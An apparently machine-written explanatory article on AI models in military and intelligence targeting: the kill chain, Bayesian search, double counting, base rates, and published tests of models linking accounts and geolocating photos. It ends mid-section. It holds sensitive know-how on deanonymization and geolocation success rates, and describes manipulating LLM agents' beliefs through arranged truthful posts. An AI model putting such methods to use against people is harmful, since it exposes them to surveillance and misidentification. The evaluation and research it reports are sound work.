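# AI models in military and intelligence targeting: locating targets from fragmentary information

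## What targeting is and where AI models enter it

Targeting means choosing people, objects or places to watch or attack, and establishing what and where they are. Armed forces and intelligence services both do it, mostly at desks. Analysts compare satellite pictures, intercepted radio traffic, informants' reports and, increasingly, what people have put online, until they can say, for example, that a vehicle is a missile launcher and was in a particular wood at six that morning. AI models can now do part of this desk work, but the evidence is patchy on how large a part, how often they make mistakes and whether anybody catches those mistakes.

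Staff officers use "targeting" to mean more than the strike itself, which is what the word usually means in the news. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026), a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes a process of working out which effects would serve a military goal and then matching capabilities to targets to produce them. The capability may be a missile, a jammer or an information campaign.

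The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, in the edition before the May 2026 revision, describes a planning cycle that takes 72 to 96 hours to produce one day's orders for air attacks. Work on the targets in those orders is called "deliberate" targeting. "Dynamic" targeting covers targets that turn up too late for the plan, and may have to be finished in minutes.

### The kill chain

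"Kill chain" is the military term for the steps from detecting a target to checking the result of the attack. The usual American version has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. In 2000 General John Jumper, then head of the Air Force's Air Combat Command, wanted this formula as a "bumper sticker" for the new century, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess*.

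Take a fictional war in which one army keeps a truck-mounted missile launcher in a forest. The crew drives out, fires and hides again.

A radar satellite detects a long vehicle on a track that was empty the day before. This is the *find* step, and it yields only a candidate, since the vehicle could be a timber lorry. To *fix* it, analysts must establish what it is and exactly where it is, so they divert a drone for a closer look and check for intercepted radio traffic of the kind launcher crews produce. They also estimate how long it will stay there. The U.S. Air Force considers a target fixed once it has been identified and located well enough to permit an attack.

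The drone then *tracks* the vehicle. Suppose the vehicle goes under trees and two similar ones come out. The analysts have lost the track, and the work goes back to "fix", possibly all the way to "find". (Tracking can also run backwards: analysts go through old recordings to see which depot the launcher came from.)

The fourth step is confusingly called *target*. Staff decide what they want to achieve, pick a weapon, estimate the harm to civilians, check the list of places they may not strike, and obtain approval. This can be the longest of the six steps. In the fifth, *engage*, they confirm that the target is hostile and give the order to strike. In the sixth, *assess*, they examine the wreck to judge whether it was a launcher or a plywood decoy, and decide whether to strike again.

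A case from the invasion of Iraq shows how much depends on the early steps. *It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) recounts that at about 2 p.m. on 7 April 2003 somebody "supposedly spotted" Saddam Hussein in a Baghdad neighbourhood. A B-1 bomber changed course at 2:48, and by 3 p.m. there was a large crater. American troops captured Saddam alive that December. If the sighting was right and he had left before the strike, the hour-long process was too slow. If the sighting was wrong, a faster process would not have helped, because the sighting needed more checking first.

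Intelligence agencies use "find" and "fix" a little differently from the Air Force. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), a set of tests by the company that makes the Claude models, describes finding and fixing as the core of a targeter's job. Finding means picking out a person, account, facility or vehicle and learning enough to know who or what it is and why it matters. Fixing means tying it to a place and time precisely enough to collect more intelligence on it or disrupt its activities. That can be a much looser standard than the Air Force's. A service that wants to put someone under surveillance may need only the right district, while an artillery crew needs a location accurate to a few metres. A claim that a model can "locate" people therefore means little unless we know which of these jobs it would be good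 enough for.

### Why every source falls short

King (2024), in *Digital Targeting*, lists four kinds of intelligence that armed forces hope to combine with AI: satellite, signal, human and open-source.

Satellite images cover a lot of ground, but they arrive late. A satellite has to pass over, and someone has to receive and interpret the image, by which time a launcher can be twenty kilometres away. Tollast and colleagues report that, because of this delay, intercepted signals have been critical in Ukraine for locating moving targets quickly. Drones can watch continuously, but there are never enough of them, and every headquarters wants the same ones. A more basic limit is that images show what a target looks like, while its importance usually lies in what it does. The U.S. Air Force admits that analysts mostly cannot observe what a target does directly and that working it out can involve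 speculation.

Radio and radar transmissions can reveal an enemy's position. Direction-finding equipment takes a bearing on the transmitter, and the frequency may suggest what sort of unit is using it. Some Russian headquarters, for example, have satellite communications in a particular band. But accuracy falls with distance, an enemy can set up false transmitters, and a careful crew stays silent. Unless the target is in a remote, unpopulated area, Tollast and colleagues expect staffs to also need aerial or satellite imagery before they can be confident that a strike will not kill civilians or waste ammunition.

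Human reports come from agents, prisoners, patrols and villagers. They can supply things no sensor picks up, like a name or an intention, but they depend on the source's eyesight, memory and motives. An informant may mistake one truck for another, pass on a rumour as something he saw, settle a score with a neighbour or work for the other side. His report may also take days to reach anyone who can use it.

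Public online material, such as photographs, videos, posts and profiles, is another source. There is an enormous amount of it, and most is irrelevant. A photograph often carries no location data, and it may be years old, a copy of a copy, or staged. The people most worth finding also have the best reasons to post nothing or to post something false.

Targeters combine sources. For example, a satellite image shows a long vehicle, an intercepted message suggests a launcher crew, and a villager reports hearing engines at night. Each piece of evidence is weak, but together they may be fairly strong. Somebody has to notice that they belong together, usually by reading through many unrelated reports.

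### Three kinds of software

People say "AI targeting" about at least three different kinds of program, which fail in different ways.

Engineers train an image-recognition model to detect objects using a large number of labelled pictures. When given a new picture, the model returns a box around part of it, a label and a score, such as "launcher, 0.83". It is fast, and its performance does not decline with repetition. It tends to do badly on things unlike its training pictures, such as a launcher under a new kind of netting, and its output does not explain why the launcher matters.

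A data platform puts satellite detections, intercepts and drone video on one map, keeps the target lists and passes work from desk to desk. The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, which the United States and NATO use. Ukraine has one called Avengers. Tollast and colleagues describe such platforms as replacing separate systems that needed very large staffs to move data between them. Much of this is ordinary database engineering that needs no AI.

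A large language model is an AI model trained on vast amounts of text, and often images, that answers requests in ordinary language. It is the newest of the three and the one that does something like an analyst's reading and reasoning, but it writes just as fluently when it is wrong. In the launcher case, an analyst could give it four hundred field reports in three languages and ask for every mention of a long vehicle near the forest. It could also suggest that two of the reports describe the same truck, summarise the rest and propose where to send the drone next.

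In practice, these programs can use one another's output, and information about uncertainty can be lost along the way. Suppose the image model gives a timber lorry a score of 0.83 as a launcher. The platform shows it as a pin on the map. The language model, asked for a summary of the sector, writes "one launcher observed". Each program has done roughly its job, but the summary leaves out the 0.83 score.

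### Decision support and autonomous weapons

All three can serve as decision support, meaning software that proposes, ranks or describes targets for people who then decide. This differs from an autonomous weapon, which selects and engages targets without further human action once switched on.

King argues that scholars have paid too much attention to autonomous weapons, particularly drone swarms, when armed forces have mainly used AI to process data for intelligence and targeting. He bases this on his reading of American, British and NATO strategy papers, American help to Ukraine in identifying Russian targets in 2022, and the British Army's siting of COVID test centres in Liverpool. The Liverpool case is weak evidence about war. His argument still seems right for the period he covers, though drones have advanced since.

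The line between the two categories is also less clear than the definitions suggest. On current Ukrainian attack drones, as Anthropic describes them, the operator locks on to the target and onboard software flies the last few hundred metres. Because a person chose the target, this is not an autonomous weapon by the definition above, although nobody is steering at the end. Tollast and colleagues imagine a case with no human in the kill chain, where a drone investigates something a satellite has detected and instantly sends coordinates to an artillery unit. None of the three would count as an autonomous weapon by itself. Tollast and colleagues also quote slides from Britain's targeting organisation, dated March 2026, that list "automation by default, human by exception" among its strategic principles. In such cases, what the person in the chain actually does and how long they have to do it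 matter more than the kind of software.

The law of war binds the attacker either way. Three of its rules come up constantly in arguments about targeting:

- Distinction: attackers must direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects.
- Proportionality: attackers must not launch an attack if they expect the incidental harm to civilians to be excessive in relation to the concrete military advantage they anticipate.
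- Precautions: attackers must take constant care to spare civilians, which includes doing everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective.

Most of this checking happens in the "fix" and "target" steps of the kill chain. The revised American doctrine, released on 1 May 2026, adds requirements for reducing and responding to civilian harm, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026).

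### What happens if analysts' labour becomes cheap

In September 2026 Anthropic argued that AI targeting should worry even people who live far from any war, because much of what protects people, programs and facilities from targeting "is not secrecy so much as cost". Some of the relevant data is free online, some is sold cheaply, and a hostile intelligence service probably holds more. But the trained labour needed to search the data and connect the pieces has been scarce. A model that supplies this labour removes the protection without anyone having to steal a secret.

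The premise about labour is plausible, and older military writing supports it. The U.S. Air Force described the staff and resources at its command centres as typically insufficient for robust target planning, and relied on help from units back home. The premise about models is newer. In one of its tests, Anthropic used bundles of simulated social media content with a median length of about 37,000 words. It estimates that an analyst would need two and a half hours just to read that much. Its Claude Mythos Preview model produced a full assessment of a bundle that size in about eleven minutes. These figures measure speed on machine-written posts. They don't show whether the assessments were correct, which matters because misidentifying someone can be worse than not identifying them at all.

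The qualifier "much of" also matters in the claim. The effort of reading traces protects people whose traces nobody has bothered to read, which today means nearly everyone with a phone. It does far less to protect the launcher crew in the forest, who use netting and radio silence to avoid leaving traces, so easier reading doesn't help find them. Anthropic says its tests mostly resemble a search for people in large cities for further monitoring, and only poorly resemble locating a target in near-real time on a thinly populated battlefield. The argument is therefore much stronger for surveillance than for strikes on hidden military equipment.

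Where it does hold, Anthropic expects that individuals and small groups who could never have hired an analyst could start doing this work, and that states with huge collections of data could finally use them. The second seems the larger change. An agency with a limited number of analysts has to assign them to the few hundred people it cares about most, and everyone else is safe because they are not worth the time. If an hour of analysis costs almost nothing, the agency no longer has to limit itself to those few hundred.

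When analysis takes less labour, armed forces can identify more candidate targets. *Redesigning NATO’s Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict*, from JAPCC, a NATO-affiliated centre for the study of air power, argues that cloud computing and AI could raise targeting capacity more than ten-fold without more human targeteers. That figure is a projection in support of a proposed redesign, not a measurement. But there is demand for more capacity. Tollast and colleagues mention a European general who wants to identify 3,000 targets a day, or about one every 29 seconds around the clock.

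The rest of the chain does not get easier at the same rate. People still have to find a free drone to confirm each candidate, estimate the harm to civilians and sign the approval, and the supply of missiles is limited. If the number of candidates grows but the number of people checking them does not, either a queue builds up or each check gets shorter. Tollast and colleagues found a number of practitioners who doubted that targeting needs such rigorous legal and ethical safeguards, on the grounds that the enemy does not feel bound by the rules. The researchers disagree, perhaps to their credit, since their paper was funded by Fujitsu, Leonardo, Systematic and Thales, technology and defence companies with an obvious interest in digital targeting.

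AI models could instead be used to check targets. A model that can search four hundred reports for signs of a launcher can also search them for signs that the vehicle is a timber lorry, or that there is a school next door. Tollast and colleagues accept that software could in theory identify targets with more certainty and estimate civilian harm better, but they say this has proved elusive so far, partly because it needs safeguards that stay in place while everyone is trying to go faster.

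## How scattered clues add up to a location

An analyst who combines a satellite image, an intercepted message and a villager's report is weighing evidence, usually by intuition. Bayes' rule is a way to do this with numbers. It is useful here mostly because it shows where people and AI models go wrong in this kind of reasoning.

### The missing boat

Suppose a boat has disappeared in one of four areas of sea, labelled A, B, C and D. The coastguard uses the planned route and the weather to estimate the chances at 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, respectively. These are the *priors*, the probabilities before new evidence comes in. A radio operator then picks up a fragment of a distress call, too broken to give a position. Engineers estimate that the probability of him receiving such a fragment is 0.1 if the call came from A, 0.2 if from B, 0.6 if from C and 0.1 if from D.

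These figures are *likelihoods*. The 0.6 means that if the boat were in C, a fragment like this would turn up six times out of ten. People often misread this as a 60% chance that the boat is in C.

Bayes' rule combines the two sets of numbers:

P(area | fragment) = P(fragment | area) × P(area) ÷ P(fragment)

You multiply each prior by its likelihood, then divide each product by the sum of all the products. The four products are 0.04, 0.06, 0.12 and 0.01, which add up to 0.23. The new probability for C is 0.12 ÷ 0.23, or 52%.

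| Area | Prior | Likelihood of the fragment | After one report | After counting it twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 0.1 | 17% | 4% |
| B | 30% | 0.2 | 26% | 13% |
| C | 20% | 0.6 | 52% | 81% |
| D | 10% | 0.1 | 4% | 1% |

Area C has gone from third most likely to most likely, though the boat is still almost as likely to be somewhere else. Only the ratios between the likelihoods matter. A fragment that the operator was equally likely to hear from all four areas would change nothing, however dramatic it sounded.

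A search that finds nothing is also evidence. Suppose a plane searches C, where it would spot the boat 90% of the time, and sees only water. The likelihood of seeing nothing is 0.1 if the boat is in C and 1 if it is elsewhere, so C drops from 52% to about 10%, and B now leads with 49%. If fog had cut the plane's chance of spotting the boat to 50%, C would have dropped only to 35%, level with B. Searchers who overrate their sensors therefore give up on the right area too early.

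### Learning from wrecks

Navies and coastguards developed this search method to find things they had lost. *Search Theory* (2017), a profile of the mathematician Lawrence Stone published by INFORMS, an operations research society, credits Bernard Koopman with founding the field in a 1946 report. Analysts helped search for an American hydrogen bomb that fell into the sea off Spain in 1966 and, two years later, for the submarine USS Scorpion, lost near the Azores.

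Experts wrote down nine scenarios for the loss of the submarine Scorpion and weighted each by how credible they found it. Analysts simulated where the wreck would lie under each scenario and merged the results into one map. Richardson and Stone (1971) report in *Operations analysis during the underwater search for Scorpion* that the wreck was within 260 yards of the cell that had looked most probable before the search began. The submarine was lost in May but not found until October, partly because the sonar was poor.

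The best-documented case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009. Searchers knew its last reported position and that it had come down within 40 nautical miles of it, but after two years they had not found the wreck. French investigators then hired a team that included Stone. Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014), in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, describe how they built their prior from three scenarios:

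- The wreck could be anywhere in the circle with equal probability (weight 0.35).
- It was probably close to the last position, as in nine earlier accidents in which pilots lost control at altitude (weight 0.35).
- It lay where winds and currents, run backwards, would put the bodies that ships had recovered from the surface (weight 0.3).

The team then applied Bayes' rule to four failed searches in turn. The 2011 search started in the middle of the resulting map and found the wreck within a week.

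Stone and colleagues claim that planning the 2010 search without Bayesian methods delayed the discovery by up to a year. They were promoting the method, and one wreck doesn't prove it. But the 2010 search does look overconfident. A group of oceanographers had also run the drift backwards, thrown out the trajectories they considered outliers, and drawn a rectangle that they said had a 95% chance of containing the wreck, but the wreck was outside it. Using the same group's estimates of ocean currents, Stone's team got possible crash sites that spread far beyond the 40-mile circle, so they gave the drift evidence the lowest weight.

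All the weights in these searches were somebody's judgement. Koopman objected to such subjective probabilities, but Stone thought the theory was hard to apply without them, because a crash happens only once and nobody can count how often it happens in each place. Stone seems right, but any probability attached to a target also depends on judgement, so a figure of 52% is only as reliable as the estimates used to calculate it.

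### Counting one report twice

In the boat example, suppose a second coastal station reports a broken call that fits C. If its operator heard the call himself, and his chances of error were independent of the first operator's, the coastguard should multiply by the likelihoods again, which raises C to 81%. If he was only passing on what the first station had told him, the coastguard has learned nothing new, and C should stay at 52%. The two reports could be worded identically in either case.

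Intelligence analysts and journalists call it *circular reporting* when information seems to come from several independent sources but really comes from one. The *Circular reporting* page on Kris Yotam's wiki gives the Niger uranium forgeries of 2002 as a classic instance among intelligence agencies. It can also happen without anyone lying. Suppose a villager glimpses a truck and mentions a long vehicle to a patrol and to his cousin. The cousin tells an informant, and an allied service summarises the patrol's report. An analyst then has three reports of a launcher from three organisations, all based on that one sighting.

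The more general error is *false independence*, which means treating clues as separate when they share a cause. Stone's team faced this problem in the Air France search. In 2009, ships had listened for the acoustic beacons on the aircraft's two flight recorders and heard nothing. The team estimated from earlier crashes that each beacon had an 80% chance of surviving, and assumed that a ship in range had a 90% chance of hearing a working one. If the beacons survive or fail independently, the chance of hearing at least one is 92%, so silence should cut the weight of a searched area to 8% of its previous value. If they sit so close together that whatever destroys one destroys both, the chance is 72%, and silence should cut the weight only to 28%.

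The team thought it more likely that the two beacons had survived or failed together, and settled on 77%. They also drew a second map that assumed neither beacon had worked, and that map turned out to be better. The wreck was in an area the ships had already covered, and the beacon that investigators recovered gave no signal even with a full battery. A. H. Welsh points out in his *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014) that the searchers would have missed the wreck if they had treated that area as cleared.

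A *naive Bayes* classifier is designed to multiply the likelihoods of all its clues as if they were unrelated within each category, even when they aren't. In an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, retired US Army targeting officer Jesse Crifasi describes a *Naval Engineers Journal* study that rejected the method for targeting because it treats speed, altitude and heading as independent.

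Clues that share a cause should not be counted separately. An aircraft coming in to land, for example, is slow, low and pointed at the runway, all for the same reason. In a place with one hostile aircraft for every fifty harmless ones, an aircraft might have a speed, altitude and heading that are each four times as likely for a hostile aircraft as for a harmless one. Naive Bayes treats the three readings as independent, multiplies 4 × 4 × 4 and puts the chance that the aircraft is hostile at 56%. If all three readings follow from a single manoeuvre, they count as one clue, and the correct figure is about 7%.

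Most real clues fall between copies and independent observations. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, tested whether language models can handle such clues. In their made-up cases, two sources sent three reports each, every report was right 65% of the time, and the prompt stated exactly how strongly each source's errors were correlated. Three agreeing reports from one source are worth 1.7 independent ones at a correlation of 0.3, about 1.3 at a correlation of 0.6, and one if they are exact copies.

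Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol weighed the reports almost perfectly. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model run with reasoning off, counted three copies of a report as about 2.9 separate reports. Telling the models to count each source only once, the obvious fix, made the two stronger models less accurate when the reports were independent, because they discarded good evidence. In the field, nobody tells the model how correlated the reports are.

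Repetition can make AI models much more likely to accept a false claim. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, showed models false claims about invented people. The small model phi4 accepted 21% of them after one news report and 90% after three identical reprints from different outlets. The even smaller Llama 3.2 went from 6% to 71%. A note explaining that the reprints were all one wire story made little difference to either model. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 76% of the claims with three reprints, but none when it was also given the note.

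Metales and colleagues examined 200,000 news articles from 2017 to 2019 and matched 18.9% to a near-copy in another outlet. When they had language models reword articles, their text-matching software caught none of the rewrites. The models are old or small, so the exact rates matter less than the finding that copies are common and easy to disguise.

A model may overcount reports that come from the same source even if it can tell that they do. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) tested models on medical papers, some of which reported on the same clinical trial. The models gave these papers too much weight as independent evidence, even when they could recognise in a separate task that the papers shared a trial.

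### Flagging people in a large population

The coastguard was looking for one boat and knew it existed. A security service looking for members of an armed group has to sort a whole population, so it needs other measures of success. *Precision* is the share of flagged people who are members. *Recall* is the share of members whom the system flags. The *base rate* is the share of the population that belongs to the group.

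If 20,000 of a city's 1,000,000 adults are combatants, the base rate is 2%. A classifier with 90% recall would flag 18,000 of the combatants. With a false-positive rate of 5%, it would also wrongly flag 49,000 of the 980,000 civilians. Of the 67,000 people flagged, 27% would be combatants.

So nearly three out of four people on the list are civilians, even though the classifier sorts 95% of the city's adults correctly. There is one combatant for every 49 civilians, and the classifier is 18 times as likely to flag a given combatant as a given civilian (0.9 ÷ 0.05), so by Bayes' rule the odds that a flagged person is a combatant are 18 to 49.

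Testing on equal numbers of combatants and civilians can hide the problem. If engineers try the same classifier on 1,000 of each, it flags 900 combatants and 50 civilians, a precision of about 95%. To reach even 90% precision in the city with the same recall, they would have to cut the false-positive rate from 5% to about 0.2%. The same arithmetic applies to any system that scores most of a population, as Israel's Lavender reportedly did in Gaza.

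A second check helps a lot if its errors are independent of the first's, but adds nothing if it repeats the same mistakes. If another classifier with the same error rates but unrelated errors checks the 67,000 people, 18,650 remain, 87% of them combatants. If the second classifier uses the same phone records and makes the same mistakes, all 67,000 remain and precision stays at 27%. The same is true of a human reviewer who looks only at the phone records.

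Researchers often combine precision and recall in one number, *F1*, which is their harmonic mean: 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Anthropic uses it to score how well models link accounts and classify people. F1 is low when either precision or recall is low. A system that flags everyone in the city has 100% recall and 2% precision, so its simple average is 51%, but its F1 is only 0.04. The classifier above gets 0.41 in the city and 0.92 on the balanced test, so an F1 score means little without the base rate. F1 also gives precision and recall equal weight, which is reasonable for comparing models but hard to defend when low precision means attacks on civilians.

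*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and how often the answer is right. If a system assigns 80% confidence to each of a hundred locations, about eighty should be correct. Double counting makes the stated confidence too high, even when the best guess stays the same. In the boat example, C is the best guess whether the reports are counted as one or two, so a test that checked only the best guess would miss the error. But someone who kept making that mistake would state 81% confidence and be right 52% of the time. If a commander requires 75% confidence before approving a strike, the mistake would push the estimate over that threshold.

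People have this problem too. Richards Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) collects articles he wrote for the CIA on how analysts reach judgements from incomplete information. According to a passage quoted in *Partial review / thoughts / summaries of "Psychology of Intelligence Analysis"*, once experienced analysts have the minimum they need for an informed judgement, more information generally makes them more confident but not more accurate. A model that can produce another fifty relevant reports in a minute may therefore make its users more confident without making them more accurate.

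### What a language model adds

The boat example gave the list of areas, the priors and the likelihoods, so only a little arithmetic was left. In intelligence work, getting those inputs is most of the labour, and a language model can help with that part.

An AI model helps partly by finding the few relevant lines in a pile of mixed reports. Earlier software needed that material put into tables first.

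A model can also use broad general knowledge to interpret details as evidence. Portuguese on a shop sign suggests Portugal or Brazil, but cars driving on the left rule out both and make Mozambique a much better guess. The facts behind this inference are public, but someone has to know both and think of them together. In Bayesian terms, the model supplies rough likelihoods for clues whose frequencies nobody has measured.

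Finally, a model can propose explanations that people haven't considered. If the coastguard leaves area E off its list, it has in effect given E a prior probability of zero, which no amount of evidence can raise. A model asked for alternatives might suggest E and list what the coastguard would expect to see if the boat were there and which existing reports already rule it out.

This does not show that a model applies Bayes' rule internally or calculates the percentages in its answers. Shao and colleagues' good results came from problems where the prompt contained every number needed. With real reports, a model may write "80% likely" mainly because the phrase suits the tone of the paragraph.

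### How model inference fails

One failure is that a model treats a plausible connection between two true facts as established. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, gave 14 models collections of posts built from true material and arranged to suggest a rumour that no single post established. Twelve of the models accepted more than 65% of the rumours. In a case drawn from a siege at a Sydney café, the posts mentioned hostages and a count of 13 people, which could have included people who weren't hostages. One model accepted, with a stated confidence of 0.88, that there were 13 hostages.

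Hu and colleagues designed the posts to mislead, so the rate for ordinary material is probably lower, and an unsupported claim may still be true. But review didn't fix the problem, which should worry a targeting staff. Acceptance stayed above 50% when the researchers ran each model five times and took a majority vote, and when they had another model review the five reports. Five runs of one model on the same posts don't provide five independent pieces of evidence. A monitor that checked whether any individual post directly supported the claim worked better, raising the accuracy of four models by between 5.6 and 29 percentage points.

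Models can also anchor on a famous name. In one of Anthropic's photo tests, weaker models favored a better-known pub with the same name as the one in the picture. A likely reason is that famous places appear more often in training text, so the model starts with too high a prior for them. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models adopt another source's error more readily when it matches an answer they already find plausible, so a model may be less likely to catch the mistake if the analyst also suggests the famous pub.

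A clue about something that moves loses value with time. The bodies from Flight 447 had been drifting for at least five days when ships recovered them, long enough to spread the possible crash sites beyond the search circle. Similarly, the likelihoods based on a week-old photograph of a launcher should flatten out until the photograph gives almost no information about where the launcher is today. A language model may know this and still not apply it. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* cites work by Wallat and colleagues in which larger models could explain the relevant difference in time but did not consistently use it in their final answers. What a model learned in training is also out of date by the time anyone uses it, and a unit may have left its barracks since.

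The theory of searching for lost wrecks hardly covers deliberate deception, because wrecks don't try to hide. Stone's 2016 book on searching for moving targets has only one chapter on targets that try to evade or cooperate with the searcher, according to INFORMS. Suppose the missing boat belongs to smugglers, and there is an even chance that they faked the radio fragment to point to C. They would be equally likely to do so wherever they were, so a faked fragment has the same likelihood, say 0.6, for every area. Averaging the fake and genuine cases gives likelihoods of 0.35, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.35. The probability of C drops from 52% to 29%, and A is again the most likely area, at 34%.

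To make that correction, an analyst has to consider who might have wanted the clue found. This is hard to judge from text alone, and a false label can make it harder. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* found that a claim about where evidence came from changed how much weight models gave it, even when nothing they were given verified the claim.

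## Tests of whether models can identify and locate people

Whether those failures matter in practice depends on how often models are right when given the kind of material a targeter has. On 10 September 2026 the Frontier Red Team at Anthropic, a group that looks for dangerous abilities in AI models, published a post reporting three tests of this. In one, models had to work out which social media accounts belonged to the same person and whether that person was of interest. In the other two, they had to locate people from photographs or tweets. The post also reports simulated tests of drone software.

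Anthropic tested four of its own models (Mythos Preview, Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) and two open-weight models from Chinese developers, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2. Anyone can download open-weight models and run them without the developer's supervision. Anthropic uses the results to argue for policies such as protecting the democracies' lead in AI chips, so it matters whether outsiders get similar results. They mostly do on photographs, but the outside evidence for the other two tests is less direct.

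### Linking accounts to people

Identity correlation means judging that accounts on different platforms belong to the same person. To test it, Anthropic had a model write the WhatsApp, Telegram, Instagram and Facebook activity of invented people in two fictional protest movements, one in Mexico City and one in Kolkata. This gave 200 tasks (68 easy, 68 medium and 64 hard). Difficulty depended on factors such as the number of accounts and how much evidence connected them. The models being tested also had to sort people into those with useful information, their close associates, and bystanders. Anthropic scored both the matching and the sorting by F1.

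Mythos Preview did best at both linking and classification. On linking, Kimi K3 roughly matched the leading models on easy and medium tasks, but fell behind when the posts were noisier and the people of interest concealed themselves better. Classification scores were closer together, with Kimi K3 about level with Mythos 5 and Opus 5, and Sonnet 5 last. A perfect score was probably impossible, because some of the invented people left too little evidence.

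No real person wrote any of the posts, which is the obvious weakness. Anthropic admits that they contain repetitive, artificial phrasing, which could bias the scores. The accounts would be easier to link than real ones if the generating model gave each character a pet phrase, and harder if it made everyone sound alike. Anthropic therefore treats the scores as a rough ranking of models, not as an estimate of how they would do on real people, which seems right. The measured speed, about 11 minutes for a median sample, is easier to trust.

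The best evidence on real accounts comes from *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, mainly at ETH Zurich with one at Anthropic, used models from Google, OpenAI and xAI. So that they could check people's identities, they chose 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had posted the link on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. They removed the links, names and other direct identifiers, then had models search for each person among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts.

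With the threshold set so that 99% of proposed matches were correct, the models found 45.1% of the people. An older method, which compares lists of attributes such as cities and programming languages, found 0.1%.

People who reveal less are much harder to match. Lermen and colleagues also tried to link Reddit users across film forums using only their opinions about films. At 99% precision, they matched 2.8% of users. At 90% precision, they matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. These results, based on evidence from real people, agree with Anthropic's finding that scores fall when evidence is sparse.

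Recall fell slowly as the number of candidates grew. On the LinkedIn task at 90% precision, it was 68% with 1,000 candidates and 55% with 89,000. Lermen and colleagues extrapolate that it would be about 45% with a million, which seems plausible, though nobody has tried it.

Every person in those experiments had an account to find, but most people in a real search wouldn't. Lermen and colleagues estimate from a separate experiment on Reddit accounts that, if only one account in 10,000 had a counterpart, their method would still find at least 9% of the true matches at 90% precision. That would be remarkable, but their data can't establish it.

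Suppose 1,000 of ten million accounts have a counterpart, and the method finds 90 of them. To have 90% precision, it can make only ten false matches among the other accounts, or about one in a million. The researchers tested 5,000 accounts with no counterpart. Even if the method matched none of them falsely, its true false-match rate could easily be one in 5,000, which would produce about 2,000 false matches alongside the 90 real ones. Only about 4% of the matches would then be right.

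In another experiment, Lermen and colleagues gave an AI agent, a model that can carry out many steps by itself, descriptions of 338 Hacker News users and access to web search. The agent correctly named 226 of them (67%), named the wrong person 25 times and gave no answer for most of the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

The 67% recall is probably too high for people who try to hide, because these people never had. Lermen and colleagues accept this but argue that precision should stay the same, since a well-calibrated system would decline to answer when there is little evidence. In their one experiment on people who really were anonymous, they ran the agent on 33 interviews in which scientists had discussed their past research, from a collection that Anthropic had partly redacted before publishing it. The agent named 11 scientists, and the researchers judged nine of the names to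 be right. That is far too few cases to tell whether the 82% precision differs from the 90% in the Hacker News experiment.

Like Anthropic, Lermen and colleagues see the main danger in lower cost, since a skilled investigator would recognise the same clues.

### Photographs

Geolocation means inferring where a photo was taken, or where a writer lives or has been. People can become very good at it. Georgia Tech describes how a master's student, Radu Casapu, worked out where a picture of a road was taken. A red, hip-shaped roof and white walls suggested Spain or Portugal. The trees looked like eucalyptus, which narrowed the location to northern Portugal or Galicia, and the flat, wide signposts indicated Spain.

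Anthropic gave models 6,000 photos from a public Flickr collection with their location tags hidden. It selected photos from every continent and removed those that seemed impossible to locate, such as extreme close-ups. The models had no search engine or other tools. The table also includes scores from the tweet test, discussed below.

| Model | Photos: median error | Photos: within 1 km | Tweets: median error |
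|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37 km | 23.7% | 20.1 km |
| Mythos 5 | 47 km | 23.1% | 20.9 km |
| Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% | 21.7 km |
| Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% | 31.3 km |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 385 km | 16.7% | 26.4 km |

Mythos Preview's median error was 37 km, so half of its guesses were further off than that. But it got within a kilometre on about one photo in four, which the median doesn't show. Kimi K3 and Sonnet 5 have almost the same median error, but Kimi K3 got within a kilometre 1.7 times as often. By that measure it nearly matches Opus 5, whose median error is less than half of Kimi K3's. Which model is better depends on whether the user needs the right region for most photos or the right street for a few, and the right street is useful only if the user can tell which guesses to believe.

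The pub photo that misled the weaker models showed the Stags Head in Cape Town. Mythos 5 located it correctly by combining the name with other clues in the picture. Sonnet 5 answered Wellington, New Zealand, which has a more famous Stags Head. Opus 5 also considered the Wellington pub, but went back and forth in its written reasoning and settled on Melbourne. Both answers were more than 10,000 km off. Anthropic attributes the gap between these models and the Mythos models to better knowledge of the world and better vision. This example fits that explanation but can't prove it on its own.

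Models may have seen these Flickr photos in training, possibly with their locations. Di Gisi, Fenza and colleagues complain in *Benchmarking Multimodal LLMs on Closed-World Image Geolocation* that researchers rarely test models on images that appear in no public dataset. But Anthropic repeated the test with photos from after the models' training data ends and got a similar distribution of results, so recall of individual photos probably doesn't explain the scores.

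Familiarity with popular places could still explain part of these results. *PIGEON* (Haas, Skreta and colleagues, 2023), a Stanford study of specialised geolocation models, compared four standard sets of test photos with the millions of photos, mostly from Flickr, used for training. Between 58% and 77% of the test photos were taken within 100 metres of a training photo. Knowing what popular places look like is a legitimate way to locate a photo, but it won't help much with places that nobody photographs, such as a remote forest track.

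### The comparison with GeoGuessr players

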